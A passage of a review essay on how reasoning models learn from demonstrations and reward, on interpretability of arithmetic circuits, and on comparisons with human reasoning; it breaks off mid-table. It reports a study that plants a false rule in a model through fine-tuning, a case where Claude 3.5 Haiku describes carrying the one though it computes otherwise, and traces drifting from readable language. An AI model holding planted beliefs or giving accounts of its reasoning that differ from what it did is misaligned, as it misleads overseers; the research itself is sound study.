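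Llama also did equally well when every demonstration reached a wrong solution, provided the demonstrations contained the habits. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits matter more than correctness. This agrees with the finding from fine-tuning that solutions with wrong answers do little harm. But a Countdown search can miss its target even when all its arithmetic is correct, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn equally well from false arithmetic.

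In Llama fine-tuned on demonstrations of all four habits, reinforcement learning also made backtracking and checking more common, and setting subgoals and working backwards rarer. The demonstrations had given the model several habits, and the reward reinforced the ones that helped with this puzzle.

Gandhi and colleagues then looked for the habits in pretraining text. Backtracking and checking were infrequent in 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections. The team built one set of documents rich in the four habits and another with few of them, and had a Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. They further pretrained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on the habit-rich set performed about as well as Qwen, while the other version improved little. Since the two sets had the same format and size,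 the habits probably caused the difference.

### Whether reward adds abilities or makes them reliable

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with reward-trained versions using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

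A made-up case with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B. Its average score with one attempt per problem rises from 3.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

A model given many attempts can also guess the correct answer, so Yue and colleagues read some of the traces. The base model's accuracy was above zero but below 5% on 25 GSM8K problems, and it had written at least one valid trace for 24 of them. The same was true of 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. They also found that the base models gave reasonable probabilities to the traces that their reward-trained versions wrote. They conclude that the training they studied makes existing reasoning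 paths easier to sample without creating new ones, whereas distillation can bring in new patterns from a teacher. Venhoff and colleagues drew the same contrast from their experiments on models' internal activity.

Li and Liu's distinction between elicitation and creation shows that how much this matters depends on how many attempts one considers realistic. A model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt succeeded. Pass@k also doesn't show whether two models reached an answer by the same procedure. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, might produce new abilities, and they do not claim that the limit is permanent.

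Some later results challenge their conclusion. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three of four reward-trained models kept a clear lead over their starting models as the number of attempts increased. But the comparison stopped at 16 attempts, which may be too few for the starting models to catch up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents a stronger challenge. Its method samples many attempts to find problems at or just beyond the limit of a model's ability, provides a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models all improved at both pass@1 and pass@256. Reward training can therefore be part of a process that extends a model's abilities. But the teacher introduced the new reasoning patterns and reward consolidated them, so the result is compatible with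 Yue and colleagues' account of reward alone.

### Reward after damaged solutions

Reward can also undo much of the harm done by bad demonstrations. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, on 361 versions of the GSM8K training solutions. One version was undamaged. The others combined six kinds of error, two positions for the error, ten levels of damage from 10% to 100% of solutions, and three pairings of trace and answer (only the trace wrong, only the answer wrong, or both wrong).

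A program inserted each error and carried its consequences through the rest of the solution. In one problem, the 12 students with brown eyes make up two thirds of the class. The correct calculation is 12 × 3/2 = 18, but a damaged version multiplies by 2 instead of dividing and gets 12 × 3 × 2 = 72. Most of the errors resembled a student's mistakes more than they resembled the random digits in the earlier fine-tuning experiments.

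Misra and colleagues report accuracy as pass@2, with two attempts at each problem. After fine-tuning alone, accuracy was 43.61% with undamaged solutions and averaged 13.80% when every solution was damaged. After GRPO on the original problems, accuracy was about 60% at every level of damage. The lowest final score among the 360 damaged versions was only 1.83 points below the score for the undamaged version.

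That recovery is compatible with the rule that reward needs a successful attempt, even though the worst model solved only about 0.04% of problems after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning ran for 40,000 steps with 8 attempts each. At a success rate of 0.02% per attempt, those 320,000 attempts would include about 64 successes, and each would make the next more likely. The damage may also have been easier to reverse than the low score suggests. On average, accuracy after fine-tuning fell furthest when the training solutions had a correct trace and only the final answer was wrong. A model trained on those solutions had seen sound calculations throughout, so it mainly had to learn from reward to report the result.

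The researchers then replaced the solutions with three-line demonstrations. For example, a correct one gave 786 as the answer to 26 + 760, and an incorrect one gave 26 as the answer to 655 + 115.

| Training before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO (pass@2, %) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00 |
| Full GSM8K solutions | 60.71 |
| 8 correct three-line examples | 60.93 |
| 8 incorrect three-line examples | 69.30 |

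Eight false sums cannot have taught the model arithmetic, so any effect they had must have come from something else. Misra and colleagues think fine-tuning teaches form and reward teaches function. They suggest that training on thousands of full solutions restricts the model to one style of reasoning and limits how much it explores.

One part of the form was probably just the marker that the test required before an answer. The model trained by reward alone produced poorly formatted traces, so some of its low score may come from correct answers that weren't marked properly. If the reward used the same test, the model would also have missed rewards for sound reasoning during training. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 80.1%, and models trained from the other starting points scored less than 10 percentage points higher. The demonstrations therefore affected how often the model gave an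 acceptable answer much more than whether it could give one at all.

The gap of more than eight points between the correct and incorrect examples is hard to explain by their content, so it may largely reflect variation between training runs. Most other sets of three-line examples, correct and incorrect, also led to higher scores than the full solutions did. The overall advantage of three-line examples over full solutions is therefore more credible than the ranking of any two sets of three-line examples.

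These results come from one small model and one set of school problems. Before any fine-tuning, the model could already solve 22% of the test problems in a single attempt. Its developers had checked for leaked test questions, but a model can learn a lot from similar problems without seeing the test. Reward may have restored mathematical skills that the model learned in pretraining and that fine-tuning had only suppressed.

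### Planted misreadings and the answer key

Misra and colleagues rewarded answers that matched a reliable answer key. If a model helps write the key, a mistake it learned from demonstrations can get into the key. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) studies this in *self-play*, where a model makes up the problems it trains on.

They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most n" as "less than n". In the list 4, 7, 7, 9, three values are at most 7, but the misreading gives a count of one. The demonstrations stated the false rule in words and applied it consistently. After training on 500 examples in each of two formats, the model followed the false rule in 92% of its attempts at new problems where the rule mattered. With 100 examples in each format, it did so in 75%.

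In each round of self-play, the model wrote short task descriptions, each with a program to carry out the task. It then tried each task eight times from the description alone. The researchers kept the tasks on which one to seven attempts matched the answer key, and fine-tuned the model on matching attempts. This method is simpler than GRPO, but it also trains the model only on its own successes.

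The source of the key varied. In one condition, the key was the output of the model's own program. In another, it was the output of a program written for the same description by the original model, which did not have the misreading. A control condition used tasks on other subjects. The table gives the percentage of attempts after three rounds that followed the correct reading, on problems where the two readings differ.

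| Run | Before self-play | Own program | Other subjects | Original model's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 examples, first run | 3 | 0 | 2 | 58 |
| 500 examples, second run | 3 | 1 | 2 | 28 |
| 100 examples, first run | 5 | 2 | 4 | 23 |
| 100 examples, second run | 5 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Running the model's own program did not help, because the program contained the same mistake. In the first round after training on 500 examples, its output matched the misreading on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. Running a program cannot confirm that it does what the description asks. The last column shows what is possible under favourable conditions, because the teacher was the original model's program, which was known to be free of this error. In the first run, three more rounds raised the figure to 88%.

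A correct key did not always undo what the model had been taught. The researchers had also taught it to count from zero when asked for "the k-th smallest" value, and it did so in at least 99% of attempts. The original model's program usually gave the right key, but almost none of the taught model's attempts matched it, so very few of these tasks entered the training set. After six rounds, the model still counted from zero in 96% of attempts. In a related run, the rate fell to 61%, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

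When training corrected the "at most" misreading, a new error often appeared. For the list 4, 6, 8 and a limit of 7, both readings give a count of two, so the planted model had usually answered such problems correctly. After the correction, it increasingly counted 8, the next value above the limit, and answered three. By the third round, between 18% and 38% of attempts at such problems gave too high a count. In the run that reached 88% on the original test, the model's correct answers on these problems fell from 37 to 23 out of 50.

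The training problems could not rule out this new rule, because only four of the 10,924 "at most" tasks that the model wrote had a limit that was missing from the list. In the others, counting everything up to the limit gave the same answer as counting up to the nearest value at or above it. Selecting attempts by their final answers also let faulty reasoning through. Of 840 attempts that the researchers could analyse, 11% listed a value above the limit but arrived at the right count. The planted examples, which always included the limit in the list, may also have contributed, so the size of the effect may be partly specific to this experiment.

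Running code was a much better check when the task was to predict a program's output. The base model often predicted that Python would round 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds it to the nearest even number, 54. Training on the programs' outputs reduced this mistake from about 61% of attempts to 4%. Similar training to correct mistakes about Python's remainder operation again brought a new error, in which the model sometimes gave the remainder of −90 divided by 9 as 9 instead of 0. This error also increased in one of the control runs, so the corrected examples were not its only cause.

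### When reward yields a reusable method

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, give conditions under which reward makes a particular step more common. Let p be the probability that the model takes the step on a given problem. Let Δ be the success rate of attempts that include the step minus the success rate of those that do not. Keeping only the rewarded attempts changes the step's frequency by

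p(1 − p)Δ / P(success).

Suppose a model checks its work in 10% of attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, but in only 20% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 24%, and a quarter of its successful attempts include a check. The increase from 10% to 25% matches the formula, since 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.24 = 0.15. If p, the share of attempts that include a check, is zero, the increase is zero however useful checking would be.

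Both conditions help explain the planted misreadings. The model almost never counted "the k-th smallest" from one, so p was close to zero and even a correct key had little effect. When the model's own program supplied the key for "at most", the correct reading matched it less often than the false one, so Δ was negative and the reward did not favour the correct reading.

Kong and colleagues also argue that demonstrations and reward play different roles. A demonstration usually shows several operations in one fixed arrangement, and a model can reproduce it without learning that the operations are separable. From reward on varied attempts, a model can learn which operations work in other arrangements. To test this, they combined 24 text-transforming functions in chains such as f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), fine-tuned a model on correct solutions to three-step chains, and tested it on new four-step chains.

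| Training | Accuracy on new four-step chains (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 4.8 |
| Demonstrations, then reward on single functions | 14.8 |
| Demonstrations, then reward on three-step chains | 42.6 |

Practice on single functions helped much less than practice on chains, so knowing each operation was not enough to combine them well. Reward training generalised best when its chains did not overlap with those in the demonstrations, but its results still depended on which functions the demonstrations covered. After reward training that included every function, accuracy on new three-step chains was 55% when the demonstrations had covered all the functions and 36% when they had left out four.

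These experiments are better evidence of a reusable procedure than a higher benchmark score would be, because the test chains were longer than any in training. They are still simplified, with a fixed list of operations and an exact answer for every problem. The formula also applies equally to anything that raises the success rate. In the self-play experiment, counting the next value above the limit gave correct answers on almost all the training tasks, so a reward for correct answers would have done little to discourage it.

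### Traces that drift from ordinary language

Rewarding correct answers also does not directly encourage a model to write steps that a person can follow. The best-known example is R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek thinks this happened because the base model had trained mostly on those two languages.

Demonstrations in one language do not necessarily prevent language mixing. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a distilled model with 7 billion parameters that had learned from the same readable demonstrations as R1. Its traces became less consistent in language as training went on. Adding a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language kept consistency stable. Mathematical accuracy stayed about the same, and coding accuracy fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted a similar small loss in accuracy in R1 because people preferred the more readable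 traces.

Gandhi and colleagues found a different change in Qwen's solutions to Countdown. Earlier in training, the model commented on its attempts, noting for instance that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it reached the target. The model may still have compared each result with the target, but it no longer wrote the comparison down. The change in the maze networks matters more to anyone checking their work, because rewarding correct paths made valid search traces much less common.

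R1-Zero wrote in two human languages, and Qwen's later attempts were still ordinary arithmetic, so none of these traces had become a private code. But the changes suggest that a style learned from demonstrations can fade once training rewards only the answer.

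## What the model computes inside, compared with what it writes

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write. To find out which procedure produced the text, researchers have to examine the numbers a network computes while producing it. Barez and colleagues point out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so even they have to discover its methods by experiment.

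A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it has read, and updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, attention copies information between tokens, and then a block of neurons processes each token separately. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the hidden state and adds to that state in proportion to its response. One run through all the layers is called a *forward pass* and gives the probabilities for a single next token.

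### Locating a mechanism and testing it

The basic technique is *activation patching*. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used it in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to find the parts of a model that do arithmetic. They ran the model on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the output of every component. They then ran it on another, such as "226 − 68 =", and replaced one component's output at a time with the recorded one. If a swap makes 158 less probable and 38 more probable, that component carries information that the answer depends on.

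The components found this way form a candidate circuit. To check that it is sufficient, the team replaced the activity of everything outside it with average values. They measured the circuit's *faithfulness* as

F = (s_circuit − s_none) / (s_full − s_none),

where s is a score for the correct answer when only the circuit works, when nothing does, or when the whole model does. The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B reached 0.96 on average over the four basic operations.

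Predicting a specific new answer is a harder test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. If the model had first worked out that the state was Texas, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. This change would not be expected if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, though the team also found signs that it uses such a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

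To find the activity that represented Texas, the researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The method trains a "replacement model" that imitates the neuron blocks with units that are easier to interpret. Diagrams drawn from the replacement are only hypotheses about the real model, so the researchers tested them by intervening in the real one. They found the diagrams satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

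Interventions can also test whether a model uses the information that probes find. A probe can show that a hidden state contains some quantity, as the probes for necessary quantities did in the iGSM word problems, but the model might never use it.

### Adding on a circle

Researchers understand this kind of circuit best in small networks trained on addition modulo a fixed number p. The training data contains pairs of numbers and their answers, but no written steps.

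A network trained on addition can memorise the pairs it has seen or learn to add. Often it memorises first and learns to add later, a pattern called *grokking*. It answers every training pair correctly but fails on new ones until much later in training. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, which turns errors into changes to the parameters. All their networks fitted the training pairs, but under some rules they went on memorising instead of generalising.

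Nanda and colleagues described the best-known general method in 2023. It is now called the *clock* because the network places numbers around a circle and adds their angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with 55 + 71 modulo 113, which is 126 − 113 = 13. On a circle of 113 equal steps, each step is about 3.19°, so 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°. The angles add up to 401.4°, a full turn plus 41.4°, which is the position of 13. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113 because the circle wraps around.

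The network represents an angle as two numbers, its cosine and sine. Adding two angles requires multiplying these numbers, as in the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

One circle is not enough in practice, because 14 lies only 3.19° from 13. Networks therefore use several circles at once, each with its own spacing. If consecutive numbers are k steps apart, a candidate answer c gets the score

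cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

on that circle, and the network adds up the scores. With k = 20, the numbers 13 and 14 are 63.7° apart, but 30 is now very close to 13. Using the circles for k = 1 and k = 20 together, 13 scores 2, while 14 scores 1.44 and 30 scores 1.58. More circles help to separate 13 from other candidates.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second method, the *pizza* method, in networks trained on the same task. It starts from the same circle but takes the average of the two points. The average for 55 and 71 lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at 20.7°, which is half of 41.4°. Every other pair whose answer is 13 has its average on the same line, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to identify the nearest line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. This requires absolute values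 instead of multiplication, and standard neurons can compute absolute values easily.

The pizza method is weaker when two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, because their average falls near the centre, where all the lines meet. The pizza score is the clock score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. On the first circle, this factor is 0.90 for 55 and 71 but 0.01 for 1 and 57. A pizza network should therefore be less confident for some differences between the numbers, even when all its answers are right.

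Zhong and colleagues used this prediction to tell the methods apart. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. In one network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores on each of its main circles, and the clock formula explained about 75%. When they kept only one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely for certain differences between the two numbers. A network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference in this way. The team could move networks from one method to the other by adjusting the strength of attention and the width of the network. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and others used lines or more complicated curves.

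### How different the methods are

The training set was fixed, so the examples did not determine the method. The network's design helped determine it, and chance can also play a part. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained tiny networks on addition modulo 17, with 100 random starting points for each setting. Under one setting, 18 of the 100 networks arranged the numbers in a circle, and most of the other 82 formed something like a grid. These networks had only partly learned the task. The circular ones averaged 60% accuracy on new pairs, and the others averaged 47%.

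McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract strategy, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For instance, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle similarly gives higher scores to a group of candidate answers, and the answer is the candidate that scores highly on every circle.

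In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the neurons of a network that Zhong and colleagues had classed as a clock. The inputs formed a filled disc, as expected from the pizza method, and looked nearly identical to those of a pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, designs with the two kinds of attention again gave almost the same results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that a pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, formed a doughnut shape. They regard the disc as a flattened version of the doughnut.

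Sager and colleagues found that every learning rule that generalised in their experiments produced the same circular computation, and their checks ruled out the pizza algorithm. This result may well be compatible with the one above, though they seem to conflict, because these networks also received the two numbers side by side.

How much the examples determine the procedure therefore depends on how finely one distinguishes procedures. Memorising and adding are different procedures at any level of detail. If any method that combines several circles counts as one procedure, many of these networks converged on it. At a finer level they differed, and some of those differences affect later learning. Sager and colleagues changed only how evenly the learning signal was spread over the neurons. This raised the number of neurons effectively in use from about 154 to 254 out of 256, while accuracy on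 new pairs stayed within about two percentage points. The networks with fewer active neurons then learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using idle neurons, while the others coped better when neurons were deleted at random.

### Addition inside language models

Language models have learned arithmetic from ordinary text, including many worked sums. Nikankin and colleagues found that in the middle and later layers of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each arithmetic operation. Most responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it made numbers in that range more probable. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. No single neuron could determine the answer to 226 − 68, but many of them each made the correct answer slightly more probable.

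The team called this a "bag of heuristics", a mechanism between a general algorithm and a memorised table. They sorted 91% of the important neurons into types, then switched off one type at a time. On sums that fitted the type's pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other sums. They also examined Pythia-6.9B at several points in its training and found that the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

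Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied nearly the same models and described a method much closer to the clock. They found that the hidden state for a number represents its size along a line and its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 and 46 share a position because they have the same last digit. Combining the line with a circle gives a helix.

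In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings the two numbers' helices to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the hidden state for a number with the helix they had fitted to it. At the best layer, this restored 86% as much of the correct answer's score as the original hidden state did. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they accept that the clock may be one of several methods the models use together.

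In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined that step more closely by asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using neurons that also add ordinary numbers, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though earlier work had shown that it represents months in a circle, which might suggest that it computes the answer on a clock with 12 positions.

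The evidence comes from patching in both directions. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. It gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. When they copied activity from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected total, or a number exactly 100 higher, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers, so the model had not reduced the total to a month at that stage.

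Most of this computation took place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%. Each neuron's response was periodic, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.

These neurons help reconcile the two earlier accounts. One of them responds when an even and an odd number make an odd total, which is a simple rule of the kind Nikankin and colleagues catalogued. Neurons that share a cycle together represent a position on a circle, as Kantamneni and Tegmark described. The two teams were probably describing some of the same computation at different scales, although Nikankin and colleagues think circular features are only part of the mechanism.

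None of these accounts includes the school method of adding columns and carrying. Each model reads numbers up to at least 361 as single tokens, so it never receives the digits of 226 separately, which may be one reason. Models that read one digit at a time may add differently.

### 36 + 59

Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku allows a direct comparison between a model's computation and its own description of it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the approximate total, while the other works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. The paths combine to give 95.

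The estimate can be rough. If the last digit is 5, the candidates include 85, 95 and 105, so any estimate between 90 and 100 is closest to the right answer, 95. There is no separate carry step, because the estimate already includes whatever the units contribute to the tens.

When asked how it got the answer, however, the model wrote that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one, and then added the tens. This school method correctly gives 95, but it is not what the researchers found inside the model.

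A language model learns both to add and to explain its addition by predicting text, but the training objective doesn't require the explanation to describe the method the model used. To predict the number after "36 + 59 =", the model needs some method that gives the right total, and training favours whichever method the network can learn. To predict what follows "How did you get that?", it needs to write what people usually write there, which is often a description of carrying the one. Worked solutions can therefore determine how a model explains its addition without determining how it adds.

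This is one selected example from a single forward pass through one model. It is good evidence that such a gap can exist, but it doesn't show how common the gap is.

### One forward pass and a written calculation

It is hard to draw a broad conclusion from this example, because answering 36 + 59 at once and writing out the calculation are different tasks. A model that answers at once has to do the whole calculation in one forward pass, but a model that writes out the steps can read the carry from its own trace. It would then be following the school method from step to step, even if it found that 6 plus 9 is 15 by combining a rough size with a last digit. "I carried the one" could therefore be a true account of what the model did when it wrote out the steps, even though it is false when the model answers at once.

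The results on months suggest why writing out intermediate results might change the procedure. Llama-3.1-8B usually failed at questions such as what month is twenty months after October. Yet in 63% of their interventions on questions it got wrong, Feucht and colleagues could recover the correct total (30 in this example) from inside the model. In those cases, the model had done the addition but failed to convert the total to a month. The total forms around layer 18, so only the later layers can work on the conversion. If the model wrote down the 30, it could use all its layers to start the conversion. The researchers did not test this, and writing the total might not be enough, since the model also did badly when they asked it directly for remainders after division by 12.

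A model may also do the opposite, working out the answer first and then writing steps that lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in poetry when Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. Suppressing these representations at the line break and adding one for "green" changed the probable last word, but the same change at other tokens had no effect. The team found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

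### Testing whether the written steps do the work

The most direct test is to change a written step and predict the result. Suppose a model has written the first part of the calculation for 36 + 59, and a researcher changes "carry 1" to "carry 0" before letting it continue. The model should answer 85 if it uses the written carry, because it will add 3, 5 and 0, but it should still answer 95 if it gets its answer from the original problem. Wang, Alazali and Zhong used a similar test on their small arithmetic networks.

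In a large model, an answer of 95 would be ambiguous. The model might have ignored the carry, or it might have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Patching can help separate these cases. The researcher leaves "carry 1" in the text but replaces the model's hidden states for those words with states from a sum that has no carry. If the model uses that information, the tens digit should fall from 9 to 8. Because the text contains no mistake, the model should be less likely to recheck the sum.

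Two further interventions would test the alternatives:

- After the model has written its steps, the researcher blocks attention from the final answer to the original problem. If the answer is still right, the written steps contain enough information to produce it. The block has to cover indirect routes as well, since the words in between may have picked up the answer from the problem.
- Before the first step, the researcher looks for an internal representation of 95 and removes it. If the model then writes the same steps and still reaches 95, it did not depend on having the answer in advance.

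The result of an intervention can also depend on the choice of problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps, so, like the iGSM networks, it could ignore its written steps on a short problem and still depend on them for a long one. A fair test would first measure which problems a model can solve in one forward pass, then intervene on both those problems and harder ones.

Long traces from reasoning models are much harder to study in this way. Lindsey, Nikankin, Kantamneni, Feucht and their colleagues mostly explained a single word or number that followed a short prompt. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, restate a result several times and check it by another route, so changing one copy of the result may have no effect. Venhoff and colleagues did intervene during long traces, but only to change the kind of sentence a model wrote next. To show that a long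 derivation produces the model's answer, researchers would have to follow an intermediate result through every later step that uses it and change all its copies together.

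## How model reasoning compares with human reasoning

Researchers cannot yet follow a long reasoning trace through a network's internal activity, but they can give people and models the same problems and compare their answers. If models learned human procedures from human writing, as Levine suggested, the same problems should be hard for both, and both should also make the same mistakes. Researchers have found both similarities, though people and models could show them for different reasons.

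### Errors that depend on the subject

These two arguments have the same form:

- All oaks are trees. Some trees are tall. Therefore, some oaks are tall.
- All oaks are trees. Some trees are palms. Therefore, some oaks are palms.

Neither conclusion follows, because the trees in the second premise need not include any oaks. This is easy to see in the argument about palms, because its conclusion is false. Many people would accept the argument about tall oaks because they already believe its conclusion. Psychologists call it a *content effect* when the subject of an argument influences whether people accept it.

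Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s, produces another content effect. A person sees four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7 and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct cards are A and 7, since an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people miss the 7. They do much better when an equivalent rule concerns something familiar, such as the minimum age for drinking alcohol.

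Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that large language models also showed content effects in syllogisms (arguments like those about oaks) and in the selection task. In the version they published in 2024, however, large models did much better than people on the selection task and made different errors. In 2023, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues found that Google's larger PaLM 2 models handled syllogisms more logically than people did, but still made some typical human mistakes, such as letting the order of the terms affect the conclusion.

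A model could acquire content effects without learning how people reason. Believable sentences are more common in text than unbelievable ones, so training a model to predict text could lead it to favour them whether or not they follow from the premises.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 models for content effects in everyday situations. Participants read a short scenario and chose the more likely of two completions. In one scenario, some coffee is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", because the coffee is not on the stove. 79% of people chose it, but fewer than 1% did when the scenario had stew instead of coffee.

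The models were sensitive to many of the same details as people. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted their main set of problems into 22 groups by type and wording. The groups that were hard for people were mostly hard for Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched people best (correlation 0.89). On the set that varied only an irrelevant detail, such as whether the problem involved coffee or stew, the correlation across individual problems was lower, at 0.40.

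People in a second group of 70 tended to repeat their errors when the same question came up again, so inattention does not explain the human errors. However, some of the answers counted as errors may be sensible. Someone who reads that the stew is on the table and that Ali has turned on the stove might assume that Ali is about to heat the stew.

Studdiford and Lupyan examined Gemma's attention heads, which copy information between tokens, to find out why the model's responses resemble people's. They changed either a relation that mattered to the answer, such as north to south, or a detail that did not, such as a painting to a mountain, and used activation patching to find which heads carried each kind of information. Switching off the heads most sensitive to irrelevant details reduced the match with people much more than switching off those most sensitive to the relations. They conclude that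 pattern matching makes the model human-like, and that people also rely heavily on it in everyday reasoning. But switching off the detail-sensitive heads also lowered the model's accuracy more, so part of the effect may be general damage to the model. The conclusion about people is based only on human behaviour.

The most accurate models were less like people. People averaged 71% and Gemma 4 12B averaged 61%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% and GPT-5.2 reached 87%, largely because they avoided mistakes that people often made, even though both models had learned from human text.

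Training a model to reason can also move it away from everyday judgement. The argument "Paris is not in Spain; therefore, if Paris is in Spain, the moon is made of cheese" is valid in classical logic, where any conditional with a false first part is true, but most people would find it absurd. Conversely, people readily infer from "you may have tea or coffee" that they may have tea, which does not follow in the standard logic of permission.

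In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models and three other models on ten patterns of argument, including six in which formal validity conflicts with everyday judgement. The reasoning models nearly always accepted arguments like the one about Paris. The other models, when told to think step by step, were often closer to everyday judgement, including some that shared a base model with a reasoning version.

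When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, most models of both kinds followed it almost completely. A prompt asking for everyday judgement had a weaker effect. Both kinds of model could therefore apply the formal rules, and later training seems to have changed which standard the reasoning models applied by default. However, Ozeki and colleagues took the everyday verdicts from the literature on logic and language and did not check them against ordinary people's answers. Asking whether one statement "follows" from another may also suggest a logic exercise.

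### Response times and trace length

People take longer to solve harder problems, and reasoning models write longer traces for them. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared the two in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in the journal PNAS in November 2025. They timed people to the millisecond, but counted the tokens in the models' traces instead of timing them, because a model's running time depends on its hardware.

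The seven types of problem were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgements of logical consistency, comparisons along a chain (such as A is taller than B and B is taller than C), intuitive judgements about causes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. The size of the human groups varied, with 60 people for the 168 arithmetic problems, for example, and 310 for the 84 comparisons.

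MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that, within each problem type, the problems that took people longer also drew longer traces from the models. The same pattern held across types, with arithmetic the least demanding for both people and models and ARC the most. Fedorenko called the similarity "really quite striking" because the models' developers had not tried to make them human-like. De Varda thinks the actual computation probably happens in an abstract, non-linguistic form rather than in the traces, which often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is correct.

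The match depends on how a model was trained. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, repeated the comparison on all the types except ARC. They used DeepSeek-R1, six smaller models distilled from it, and instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families that had not learned from R1's traces. For each model they calculated

r = Corr(log C, log RT),

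where C is the number of tokens written on each problem and RT is the human response time. The table gives averages.

| Models | Correlation with human response times | Accuracy (%) |
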